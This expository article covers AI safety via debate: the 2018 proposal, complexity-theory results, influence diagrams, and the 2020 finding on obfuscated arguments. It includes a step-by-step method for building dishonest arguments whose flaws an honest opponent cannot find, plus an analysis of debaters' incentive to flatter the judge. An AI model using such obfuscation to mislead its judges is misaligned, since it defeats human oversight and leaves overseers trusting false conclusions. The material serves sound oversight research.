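# Obfuscated arguments in AI debate, and why influence diagrams centred on the judge do not show them

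## Debate in 2018 and its influence diagram of 2019

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems to answer questions that people cannot check for themselves. Two AI systems argue before a judge, usually a human, and training rewards the system that the judge picks as the winner. The method belongs to scalable oversight, the field that studies how people can supervise systems more capable than they are. It relies on the judge being able to recognise an error once a rival system points it out, even if the judge would not have found it alone. In 2020, researchers found that a dishonest system can build an argument whose flaw its honest opponent cannot find with reasonable effort. Such arguments, now called obfuscated arguments, are a known weakness of debate. As background, this section describes the game as first proposed in 2018 and the influence diagram that safety researchers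 drew of it in 2019.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, began by ranking tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can do some tasks themselves, and a system can learn those by imitation. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are ones people cannot perform but can easily judge, so they can train the system by rating its attempts. Questions are harder to supervise when a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, even with an explanation, because the flaw is too subtle. A second system could point out flaws, but an alleged flaw may itself be bogus, and so may the objection to it, and so on. In debate, the systems therefore keep criticising each other until the judge has enough information to decide.

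Both systems see a question and state an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making brief statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names a winner, following an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the system that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum (one system's gain is the other's loss), so each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Because the systems choose their own answers, neither has to defend a false one. In experiments and proofs, though, researchers usually fix the roles in advance, with an honest debater defending the correct answer and a dishonest debater defending a wrong one. The two can be copies of a single network that learns by playing against itself, as the program AlphaZero learned Go, which keeps them matched in strength. After training, a user can take the opening answer and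 skip the debate.

The proposal illustrates this with a choice of holiday. One debater, Alice, recommends Alaska. The other, Bob, recommends Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after Bob's first statement would have forgotten the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's reply would not have known about the faster service. So the debate continues until one debater expects that nothing it could add would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

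The debaters never list everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the weather in February. The full case for an answer is a tree of every point, every counterpoint to it, and every reply to those, which is far too large to show anyone. A debate traces one path through this tree. If both debaters are strong, the path is evidence about the rest of the tree, because each has steered towards the other's weakest point. Irving and his co-authors compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play a game of Go, who cannot assess individual moves but can count the score and make a fair guess at who is better. OpenAI, where all three then worked, told lay readers it hoped the debaters would do the sifting for a judge who can weigh only a few arguments at a time.

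The proposal rests on its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, to be tested separately for each kind of question and judge. If the claim holds, they expect that in equilibrium both systems will tell the truth as convincingly as they can, and they hope that self-play will come close to such an equilibrium. They also list reasons for doubt. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, and training a system to be as convincing as possible sounds much like training it to deceive. They respond to the worry about deception by arguing that the obvious fix, rewarding both systems when both are honest, would make things worse. It requires a definition of honesty, which nobody has, and without one the systems could collude on a pair of consistent lies.

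Their only experiment used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that they had trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate version, two players saw the whole image, committed to different labels, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them, whereas debaters using words can make false statements. The honest player won 88.9% of six-pixel games and 85.2% of four-pixel games. When the liar did not have to commit to a label and could profit from any wrong guess, those figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move with full access to the judge, so the results reflect close to perfect play in a game small enough to search.

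### What a weak judge can settle

In its theoretical analysis, the 2018 paper replaces the human judge with an algorithm to work out which questions a debate could decide. It uses complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them.

An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard of feasibility. For an input of length 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. *PSPACE* is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The running time can be exponential in n, because a counter of n bits can step through 2ⁿ values. PSPACE includes perfect play in board games with a limit on the number of turns, and the simulation of a physical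 process for exponentially many steps if the description of its state stays small.

Let H be a polynomial-time judge that reads text and outputs yes or no. Without debaters, H can decide only the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time. If Alice can supply a supporting statement x, the answer to a question q is yes if some x makes H(q, x) output yes, written ∃x H(q, x). Problems of this form make up the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. If Bob can then reply with a statement y, Alice wins if some x makes H output yes for every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all", and so another level of difficulty that the debate can reach. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formulas cover exactly PSPACE.

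Irving and colleagues state as a theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play over polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof is brief because every PSPACE problem was already known to be expressible as such an alternating formula. If the formula is true, Alice has a winning strategy, because at each of her turns she can make a statement that keeps her winning whatever Bob says next. If it is false, Bob has a winning strategy.

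One of the paper's examples of this mechanism is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The rules require her to split the claim into a count for 0 to 7 and a count for 8 to 15. She gives four, which is correct, and three, which is one too many. Bob challenges the upper range. Alice splits it again, claiming two primes from 8 to 11 and one from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges 8 to 11. She now claims one prime in 8 to 9 and one in 10 to 11. Bob challenges 8 to 9, so Alice has to maintain that 8 or 9 is prime. She picks 9, the judge finds that it is divisible by three, and she loses. The judge has checked a few additions and one number. There are 2ⁿ numbers of up to n bits, but the debate needs only n splits. If Alice had given the right total at the start, she could have defended whichever half Bob challenged.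 Researchers call a debate recursive when it repeatedly splits a claim and follows one branch down to something checkable.

To know which half to challenge, Bob has to know how many primes each half contains. The best counting method that the paper cites takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10³⁰ for 200-bit numbers. The theorem permits this because it limits only the judge's computation. Alice and Bob have unlimited computation, so they can work out anything that follows from what they have seen, however long it would take a real machine. "AI safety via debate" describes its complexity results as analogies and says that trained systems are not expected to reach all of PSPACE.

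Two terms from the theory of proofs describe what a protocol of this kind guarantees. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define them for a yes-or-no question on which debater A argues for yes and debater B for no:

- *Completeness*: if the true answer is yes, an honest A gets the judge to say yes with probability at least c, whatever B does.
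- *Soundness*: if the true answer is no, an honest B keeps the probability that the judge says yes down to at most s, whatever A does.

The definition requires c to be above one half and s below it. Informally, completeness means that an honest debater with a correct claim can win, and soundness means that a false claim can be defeated. The PSPACE theorem shows that both hold without error (c = 1 and s = 0) when the debaters play optimally. Each guarantee concerns a strategy for the honest side, so it matters how much computation that strategy takes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the original definition sets no limit on the debaters' running time.

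Theorists still use the unlimited model to isolate how much work the judge has to do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, again assume all-powerful debaters and ask how many bits of the question and the transcript a judge has to read. They use cross-examination, in which Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation is a circuit of a million logic gates, Bob needs 20 bits to name a gate, and the judge reads three more: the value Alice gave for the gate and the values of its two inputs. For essentially every problem in PSPACE, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input. A human judge could therefore decide debates about very long computations by reading very little, provided the opponent can always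 find the bad step.

### Influence diagrams

Complexity theory describes debate by the problems it can decide. Safety researchers also wanted to see what each system in such a design would try to achieve and how, so they used influence diagrams. These graphs date from decision analysis in the 1980s, and Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended them to several agents in 2003. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) credits the two with being the first to combine causal graphs and game theory. It also lists later uses in AI safety, from studying systems that tamper with their own reward to formally defining deception and manipulation.

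An influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) sets out the usual conventions. A round *chance node* represents something that no agent in the model chooses, such as the weather or the state of a machine. A square *decision node* represents an agent's choice, and a diamond-shaped *utility node* represents a quantity that an agent tries to maximize. An arrow into a chance or utility node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision node is called an *information link* and means that the agent observes the node at the arrow's tail before choosing. If there is no information link from a node, the agent has to choose without observing it.

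A *policy* is an agent's rule for choosing. For a decision D with observations o from its incoming information links, the policy assigns a probability π(d | o) to each possible choice d. These probabilities can depend only on o. Once every agent has a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary probability model, and one can calculate each agent's expected utility.

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a job market. A worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system sees the worker's education but not their temperament, so the diagram has an information link to the hiring decision from education but not from temperament. Getting a job adds 5 to the worker's utility, while going to university subtracts 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm gains 3 from hiring a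 hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away.

The worker's best policy depends on the firm's hiring policy, and vice versa. The standard solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent could raise its own expected utility by changing only its own policy. Hammond and colleagues' definition for influence diagrams compares an agent's policy with every rule that takes the agent's observations as input. If half of all workers are hard-working, one equilibrium of the job market is that everybody goes to university and the firm hires only graduates. A lazy worker who skipped university would get a utility of 0 instead of 3. The firm expects a utility of 0.5 from each graduate it hires and would expect −0.5 from each one it rejected. In another equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone.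 Games often have several equilibria; *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) works through a small game of military deterrence that has eight.

### The diagram of debate

In June 2019 four researchers at DeepMind drew the main proposals for safe advanced AI in this notation so that readers could compare them. Their paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), places debate among the systems that answer questions. Most such systems need somebody to check the answer. If the question is which policy would give the earth a healthy climate in a hundred years, the check takes a hundred years, and following bad advice in the meantime could do great harm. In debate, the reward can come immediately because it depends on whether a system has convinced the user.

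The 2019 diagram has a node Q for the user's question and, for each of the two systems, a series of decision nodes for its statements. A node J stands for the user's judgment, and two utility nodes hold the systems' rewards, which depend on J. Colours show which decisions and rewards belong to each system, and J belongs to neither. The judge has no goal in the model and appears as part of the environment that the two systems act on. *The Oversight Game* (2025) also describes debate as a game between two AI agents with the human as a passive judge.

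How finely to draw such a diagram is up to the modeller. Everitt and colleagues note that one can usually merge several variables into a single node or split one node into several, and that the choice trades detail against a view of the whole. Merging all of a system's statements gives the smallest diagram that still represents a debate, the *single-step diagram*:

Q → A1, A2 → J → R1, R2

| Node | Kind | What it stands for | Arrows into it |
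|---|---|---|---|
| Q | chance | the question | none |
| A1, A2 | decision | the case made by system 1 and by system 2 | information links from Q |
| J | chance | the judge's verdict | from A1 and A2 |
| R1, R2 | utility | the reward of each system | from J |

Merging each system's statements into one node can create a loop. In a real debate Alice's second statement answers Bob's first, and Bob's second answers hers, so a node for everything Alice said and a node for everything Bob said would each need an arrow to the other. The merged nodes avoid this if each system speaks once, at the same moment as its opponent, or if A1 and A2 each stand for a complete plan that fixes in advance how the system would reply to anything it might hear. The judge also reads the question, which an extra arrow from Q to J would record without changing the routes from the statements to the rewards.

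Suppose the winner receives 1 and the loser −1. Then the expected reward of system 1 is 2·Pr(J = 1) − 1, where J = 1 means that the judge picks system 1, and

Pr(J = 1) = Σ Pr(q) · π1(a1 | q) · π2(a2 | q) · Pr(J = 1 | q, a1, a2),

with the sum running over all questions q and all cases a1 and a2 that the systems could make. System 1 controls one factor in that product, its policy π1. System 2 controls π2 and wants the total to be as small as possible. The last factor describes the judge. An equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best replies to each other.

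Diagrams like this treat a trained system as an agent that maximises its reward. Everitt and colleagues adopt this view as a good way to predict behaviour whatever the system's inner workings, though they name some safety questions for which it is less useful. A reader can often identify an incentive by following the arrows, without knowing any of the probabilities. For example, suppose a system predicts share prices and is rewarded for accuracy. If traders act on its forecasts, a path runs from its answer through the state of the world to its reward, and the system can earn reward through a self-fulfilling prophecy. It could forecast that a company's shares will be worthless, which would make investors flee and bankrupt the company, so that the forecast proves correct.

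*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) turned this way of reading into a theorem for diagrams with a single decision. It defines an agent as having an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if the agent's influence on X, considered separately from its other effects, affects the utility it can expect. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the agent's decision through X to its utility. *MONA* (2025) applies this criterion to a training method meant to stop systems from gaming their reward over many steps, and proves that the method removes the incentive to control later states that ordinary reinforcement learning creates.

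The criterion can be applied to debate by holding the policy of system 2 fixed, which makes A2 a chance node and leaves only one decision. The path A1 → J → R1 passes through the verdict, so system 1 can have an incentive to influence it. Suppose the question is whether a firm should interview a candidate called Eve, and system 1 can make the same true points in a cautious tone or a confident one. If the judge sides with the cautious version half the time and with the confident version 70% of the time, the expected reward is 0 for caution and 0.4 for confidence. Training will favour the confident tone, although Eve is no better a candidate. Both a better argument and flattery of the judge would raise the reward along the same path.

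This is the worry about training for persuasion from the 2018 paper, in graphical form. Debate keeps that incentive and adds an opposing one along the path A2 → J → R2. System 2 gains whenever it can show the judge that system 1 has misled them, and the 2018 paper relies on this pressure to make honesty the better policy.

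## The 2020 finding: flaws that neither debater can locate

An opponent can defeat a misleading argument only by working out what is wrong with it. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI began to test whether this happens, using human experts in place of the two AI systems. They found several ways for a dishonest expert to win and changed the rules to stop most of them, but at the end of 2020 they still had no fix for one.

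### Physics puzzles and lay judges

The experiments are based on a comparison between hiring a physicist and training an AI system that knows more than its supervisors. Paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson encourages lazy and wrong answers. If better rules can make the physicist answer honestly, similar rules might work for training the AI system. If no rules can, that training will probably fail too.

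Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, described the first half-year of this work. Two people who understood a physics problem, one in the honest role and one in the dishonest, debated it in front of a judge who did not. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation. One of them concerns an ice cube with a large air bubble inside, floating in water: when it melts, does the water level fall, stay the same or rise? (It stays the same, because a floating cube displaces its own weight of water.)

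The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single decisive argument could settle. The answer also had to follow from understanding the problem. A question about slinkies was a problem because videos showed what a slinky does, but none of the debaters could explain why.

The researchers wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. A small statistical edge for honesty would not have satisfied them, because in the theory of debate the honest side has a systematic advantage.

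For the later stage, which they reported in *Debate update* in December 2020, Barnes and Christiano recruited judges through the online platform Positly. Many of these judges were inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the team screened them. A judge had to answer all five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. The second requirement kept out people who knew enough physics to solve the debate problems unaided.

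### The failures they repaired

In the earliest debates, the debaters freely exchanged statements of up to 350 characters. This format did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on a debate and could talk to the debaters. A dishonest debater could avoid the point. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The dishonest debater stalled by pretending not to understand, and asked a new question.

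Barnes and colleagues responded with structured recursion. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four brief claims and then object to parts of the other's case. One disputed objection becomes the only topic of the next round, and the judge decides the debate on the final round, which should concern something narrow. Debaters therefore no longer gain by changing the subject. A debater could still mislead with individually true claims, so later rules added to every round the question of which answer is better given everything claimed in it. An honest debater who accepts the claims but rejects the conclusion they suggest can pursue that question.

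Narrow rounds exposed a problem with ambiguous language. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air, its displacement does not increase. If it means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but it does not follow that any water spills. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack, and the honest debater had about 250 characters to explain the trick to someone unfamiliar with displacement.

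The remedy was *cross-examination*, which originally meant questioning a saved copy of a debater. The system saves a copy each time a debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it cannot choose the convenient meaning. The honest debater can question it several times, then either attack the claim that a consistent answer makes false or show the judge that the answers contradict each other. In theory, if the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from problems in PSPACE to those in the larger class *NEXP*, whose solutions can be exponentially long but can still be checked in exponential time.

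Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debates approximated the rule. In one version, a debater surprised by an answer could go back to where the disputed word first came up and continue the debate from there. In another, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the original statement answered the question.

In an April 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Barnes explained why the judge cannot choose which claim the next round will examine. A layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of error doesn't know which accusation to follow up, but the physicists do. If a debater picked at random makes the choice, however, a dishonest debater can return to the same question at every opportunity, and the debate never reaches anything the judge can understand. Barnes and Christiano therefore introduced *recursion payments*, which deduct a small part of a debater's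 score each time that debater chooses the next subject. An honest debater who knows of a mistake can accept several deductions and recover the points by winning the final round, but a debater who searches an argument with no mistake in it cannot recover them.

Barnes and Christiano also had to change the scoring for claims about probability. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, the honest debater says 98%, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever put more probability on the actual outcome, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano replaced winning and losing with a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which a debater gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. With logarithmic scoring, the exaggerator gains ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, relative to the honest debater when the claim is true, and loses ln(0.02/0.0001),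 or about 5.3, when it is false. On average, the exaggerator loses about 0.09 (0.98 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 5.3).

All these rules help an honest debater make use of a mistake it has found, but they do little for one that knows there is a mistake and cannot locate it.

### The failure that remained

Barnes had met this situation in 2019 while arguing both sides of a question about two pipes that squirt water. She knew that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise a perpetual motion machine would be possible. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. This seemed to imply that the pressure was higher in one pipe, which should send its water further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not point to the error.

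A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument more convincing and chosen correctly anyway. Barnes and colleagues did not want to rely on that, because the judge would have had to weigh two large arguments against each other in a field the judge did not understand. They had designed recursive debate so that a judge would never need to do this.

They also described a counting debate like the one about primes, except that both debaters can count exactly only in small ranges and have to estimate in larger ones, although they know the true total. The dishonest debater overstates the total by eight. It adds about four to its estimate for each half, then divides the error again among the quarters, and so on. At every split the honest debater's estimates are too rough to show which half is worse, so it guesses. After ten splits there are 1,024 small ranges, of which roughly eight contain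 an error, so the debate ends in a range with an error less than 1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano gave the general problem its present name. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are. A few flawed steps make the argument invalid, but it has so many steps that a simple search is unlikely to find one of them. An honest debater can truthfully say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

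Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might take more computation than any real debater has. The new observation was that people arguing in ordinary language could often bring this about deliberately. Barnes and Christiano describe a general method for doing so:

1. Start with the answer to be defended, whether or not it is true.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
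3. Make sure that the subclaim is substantial enough to support the answer if it is false and the judge assumes it to be true.
4. Make sure that it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeat the procedure on whatever the opponent challenges.

The 50% in the second step hides the flaw. Since the answer is wrong, either the subclaim is false or it does not imply the answer. An opponent that was 95% sure the subclaim was false would challenge the subclaim, but at 50% it cannot tell which of the two to challenge. If it challenges the subclaim, half the time the dishonest debater is defending a true claim. If it challenges the implication, the dishonest debater gets to assume the subclaim, which is false half the time, and wrong conclusions follow easily from a false assumption. After many rounds, the dishonest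 debater has either reached a true claim to defend or collected several false assumptions to argue from.

### Four leaves, one of them false

Formal logic allows a version in which every step can be checked. Let F be a false claim that the dishonest debater has to defend. In logic "X implies Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. The dishonest debater picks a statement A, which both debaters think is 50% likely to be true, and argues:

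- (1) A
- (2) A implies F

Together these do imply F, so there is nothing wrong with the inference. To defend (1), the debater picks another uncertain statement B and splits the claim again:

- (1.1) B implies A
- (1.2) (B implies A) implies A

To defend (2), it does the same with a statement C:

- (2.1) C implies (A implies F)
- (2.2) (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F)

Exactly one of these four leaves is false. Suppose first that A is true. Any implication with a true conclusion is true, so (1.1) and (1.2) both hold. "A implies F" is false, because A is true and F is false. If C is true, then (2.1) is false because it has a true premise and a false conclusion, while (2.2) is true because its premise is false. If C is false, then (2.1) is true and (2.2) is false, for the same reasons.

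Now suppose A is false. Then "A implies F" is true, which makes (2.1) and (2.2) true. If B is true, (1.1) is false because it leads from a truth to a falsehood, and (1.2) is true because it starts from a falsehood. If B is false, (1.1) is true and (1.2) is false.

| A | Other statement that matters | False leaf |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | 2.1 |
| true | C is false | 2.2 |
| false | B is true | 1.1 |
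| false | B is false | 1.2 |

If A, B and C are independent and each is 50% likely to be true, each leaf has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. The honest debater can be certain that F is false without knowing which leaf to challenge.

The trick works on any claim X. For any statement D, "D implies X" and "(D implies X) implies X" together imply X. If X is true, both parts are true, and if X is false, exactly one is false. Each further level therefore doubles the number of leaves without adding a flaw. If X is false, ten levels give 1,024 leaves, one of them false, and the honest debater has to choose the right branch ten times in a row to reach it. A debater that guesses succeeds in one debate in 1,024. One that has some idea about each uncertain statement and chooses correctly 60% of the time reaches the flaw in 0.6% of debates, and one that chooses correctly 90% of the time reaches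 it in only about 35%.

The protocol lets an honest debater express what it knows here. Under a rule about dependent answers, it can assign a probability of 50% to A and 0% to the second claim, assuming A is true. This tells the judge that the two claims cannot both be true, but does not identify a false statement for the judge to examine.

### The RSA example

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. Fast tests can show that a number is composite (has factors other than 1 and itself) without finding the factors. So two debaters can both know that RSA-2048 is composite without being able to name its factors.

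When asked whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself, the dishonest debater says no and offers two supporting claims: there is no such factor below some number X, and there is none above it. In the original example, the claims cover all possible factors, but it is simpler to cover only the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. The smaller of its two prime factors must be in that range, so exactly one of the claims is false. An honest debater who could reliably tell which claim is false, at this split and every later one, could factor RSA-2048. Guessing would almost certainly fail because the range contains about 10³⁰⁸ numbers.

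The honest debater makes its own argument by running a primality test that reports the number as composite and proving that the test is reliable. The proof shows that a certain lemma is true and that the lemma implies the test never wrongly calls a number composite. The dishonest debater can answer this just as the honest one answered the claims about factors, by saying that some step of the proof must be wrong but that it doesn't know which. However far the debaters expand the two arguments, they reach a step that one calls correct and the other calls probably correct.

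The example assumes that factoring is hard, which needs qualifying as of December 2026. In September, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt factoring software to graphics processors, and factored an 896-bit challenge number with about 30 GPU-years of computation (Eisele, 2026, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*). That number is far smaller than RSA-2048, and at the end of November *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (America 2.0, 2026) listed no published method that would make factoring fast. On December 5, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm, and neither the companies nor the US government have identified the affected standards or said whether the weaknesses break them or only weaken them (Johnson, 2026,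 *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). Factoring is therefore hard by every public method, though a secret method may make it easier. If a fast method were found, the example could use any other problem where one can know that a solution exists without being able to find it.

Barnes and Christiano did not believe that this example would defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. The honest debater could probably persuade a judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. The opponent should then be able to find any mistake in the proof, so its failure to find one counts in the proof's favour. The dishonest argument gains no such support, because everybody expects the search for its flaw to fail. Barnes told Filan that the proof would not be very long. A rule against arguments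 that hide this kind of search problem might therefore be enough. The physics debates worried the team more because they saw no such difference between the arguments there.

### Why an honest argument looks the same

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three physics problems: an iceberg, a circular train track, and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with the dishonest side's answer to it, and the answers below a node are supposed to together support the answer above. They saw no easy way to find the flaw in a tree without looking over every node. At the early branches, they could not tell which half of the tree contained it.

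For comparison, the researchers began two honest trees for correct answers. These arguments were also long and depended on many steps being right at once. With less than half of the argument expanded, there were already around 30 nodes. One of the trees had more than 20 nodes when only one branch had reached a leaf. Its honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had looked at one particular node, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including the buoyancy of the air.

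The debaters also disagreed very little at the leaves. In the honest trees, the largest gap was between one side's probability of nearly 100% and the other's 96%. To favour the honest debater, a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim about unfamiliar physics, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. Yet such small differences decide whether the conclusion stands. If an argument needs 30 independent steps, each 96% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is only 29%. If each step is 99.9% likely, that probability is 97%.

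The judge therefore sees the same thing whether the argument is honest or obfuscated. One debater presents a complicated argument and says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it. The other says there is almost certainly a flaw somewhere but cannot point to it. Every step that anybody checks turns out to be correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step does if it is obfuscated.

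Checking steps at random separates the two only slowly. Take a dishonest argument with one flawed leaf among 1,024 and an honest one with none, and a judge who at first considers them equally likely. The judge checks 100 leaves chosen at random, never makes a mistake, and finds all 100 sound. An honest argument passes this test every time. The dishonest one passes with probability 1 − 100/1,024, or about 0.902. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the argument is dishonest is now

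0.902 / (1 + 0.902) ≈ 0.47.

After 100 sound checks, the judge's probability that the argument is flawed has fallen only from 50% to 47%. Lowering it to 5% would require checking about 970 of the 1,024 leaves. But if the dishonest argument needed 64 flawed leaves to reach its conclusion, the same 100 sound checks would lower the probability to about 0.1%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument when a random search would have exposed a flaw that made it wrong, either because the argument is small or because it can be wrong only if many of its steps are wrong.

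No rule about the burden of proof solves this. The 2019 rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not show a flaw, which lets a false claim survive behind an obfuscated argument and so gives up soundness. If a debater could instead win by asserting that a flaw exists somewhere, it could defeat every long honest argument, and completeness would be lost. To avoid both problems, the honest debater would have to convince the judge that the opponent could easily find any flaw in the honest argument. According to Barnes and Christiano, this can fail if the claim is not true, if the honest debater does not know whether it is true, or if the debater knows from long experience with similar problems but cannot pass that experience on to the judge.

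Anyone can check the logical construction, which needs only a supply of statements whose truth neither debater knows. But the claim that obfuscated arguments are easy to make in ordinary subjects is a judgement based on a few examples. Barnes and Christiano write that, as far as they could tell, it was possible to make one for every physics question they were studying. They report no figures for how often judges were right, with or without obfuscated arguments, so it is unknown how far the debates fell short of the 90% target. Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" the effect, but had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed" them.

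The team also did not properly test whether the flaws were hard to find. A commenter noticed that in the ball problem, the honest debater had spread its doubt evenly over all the parts of the argument, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The team was asked whether it had shown these trees to other experts. The reply was "Not systematically", with the remark that people may not be naturally good at a strategy that AI systems could master. This gap matters because a better physicist might easily see a flaw that one debater misses, and then the problem would lie with the debater. The benefit to a dishonest debater is also less clear in free conversation, which offers many other ways to confuse a judge.

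### Ways round the problem, and the limit they run into

Banning long arguments in which everything depends on everything else would exclude honest trees as well as obfuscated ones. Honest arguments can also differ from the reasoning by which the debater reached its belief, so such a difference is not a reliable mark of obfuscation. An expert takes short cuts based on intuition, and in a debate has to justify each of them or build a longer argument without them. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might become suspicious of an argument about forces where one about energy would be simpler, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges are in that position in most fields.

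A commenter proposed that the honest debater should open a second debate about whether the argument is obfuscated. A reply called this the obvious next step but explained why it may not be enough. The honest debater's reason may be that it has solved many physics problems and found that this approach usually works badly, and no short chain of steps would lead a layperson to the same view. In principle, the debater could claim that the approach did badly in both halves of its past cases and invite the opponent to challenge one half. But neither debater remembers every case, so this argument is also too large for anyone to search.

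Barnes and Christiano hoped that a separate method, now called *imitative generalization*, would cover knowledge of this sort. It searches for written rules that people find plausible in advance and that let them predict the training data well. Barnes's example is a model that must recognise dog breeds after seeing huskies only in snow. The rule "white background means husky" fits those pictures, but a person reading it would reject it. Barnes did not think the method was workable yet, because a rulebook that captured everything in a large network would be too long for anyone to read.

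The most practical suggestion was for each side to write out its whole case before the debate, in language the judge can understand. The opponent could then quote any passage and demand the sentences that support it. The reply was that this works and is close to how one would probably run debate in practice. But the amount of writing grows with the length of the argument, and recursive debate was supposed to settle arguments far too long for anybody to write out. Barnes and Christiano add that if both debaters can write out their entire proofs, there is hardly any need for a debate, because a model trained to imitate a human checker could check each proof for mistakes.

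They state the resulting limit in the language of complexity theory. If the debaters, and not only the judge, run in polynomial time, one can trust only conclusions in the class *MA*. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power and may lie. He sends Arthur a single proof of polynomial length, and Arthur checks it in polynomial time, with the help of random coin flips. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if Arthur can check in such a way that:

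- when the true answer is yes, some proof makes him accept with probability at least 2/3;
- when the true answer is no, every proof, however cunning, makes him accept with probability at most 1/3.

MA is thus NP with a checker who may use randomness. It contains the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check, with a small risk of error that Arthur can reduce by repeating his check. It lies inside PSPACE, which theorists generally believe is much larger. Barnes and Christiano offer the comparison only as an analogy for trained systems. Debate could still help people verify arguments too long for them to follow unaided, but those arguments might have to be small compared with the computation used to train the debaters.

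Barnes and Christiano acknowledged that a complaint about being confined to MA may sound academic, but in the physics debates it meant that experts often couldn't prove to a stranger what they knew. Experts can be justified in having 90% confidence in far more answers than they could defend, in a reasonable time, with an argument whose every step a layperson can verify. They can keep their reasoning short by using concepts they trust, often from experience. Without those concepts, the argument becomes long, and its structure no longer matches anything the expert knows well enough to search for mistakes. Barnes and Christiano expected the same of a model that has learned its own concepts from data, and they believed that many important decisions could not rest on arguments short or robust enough to check.

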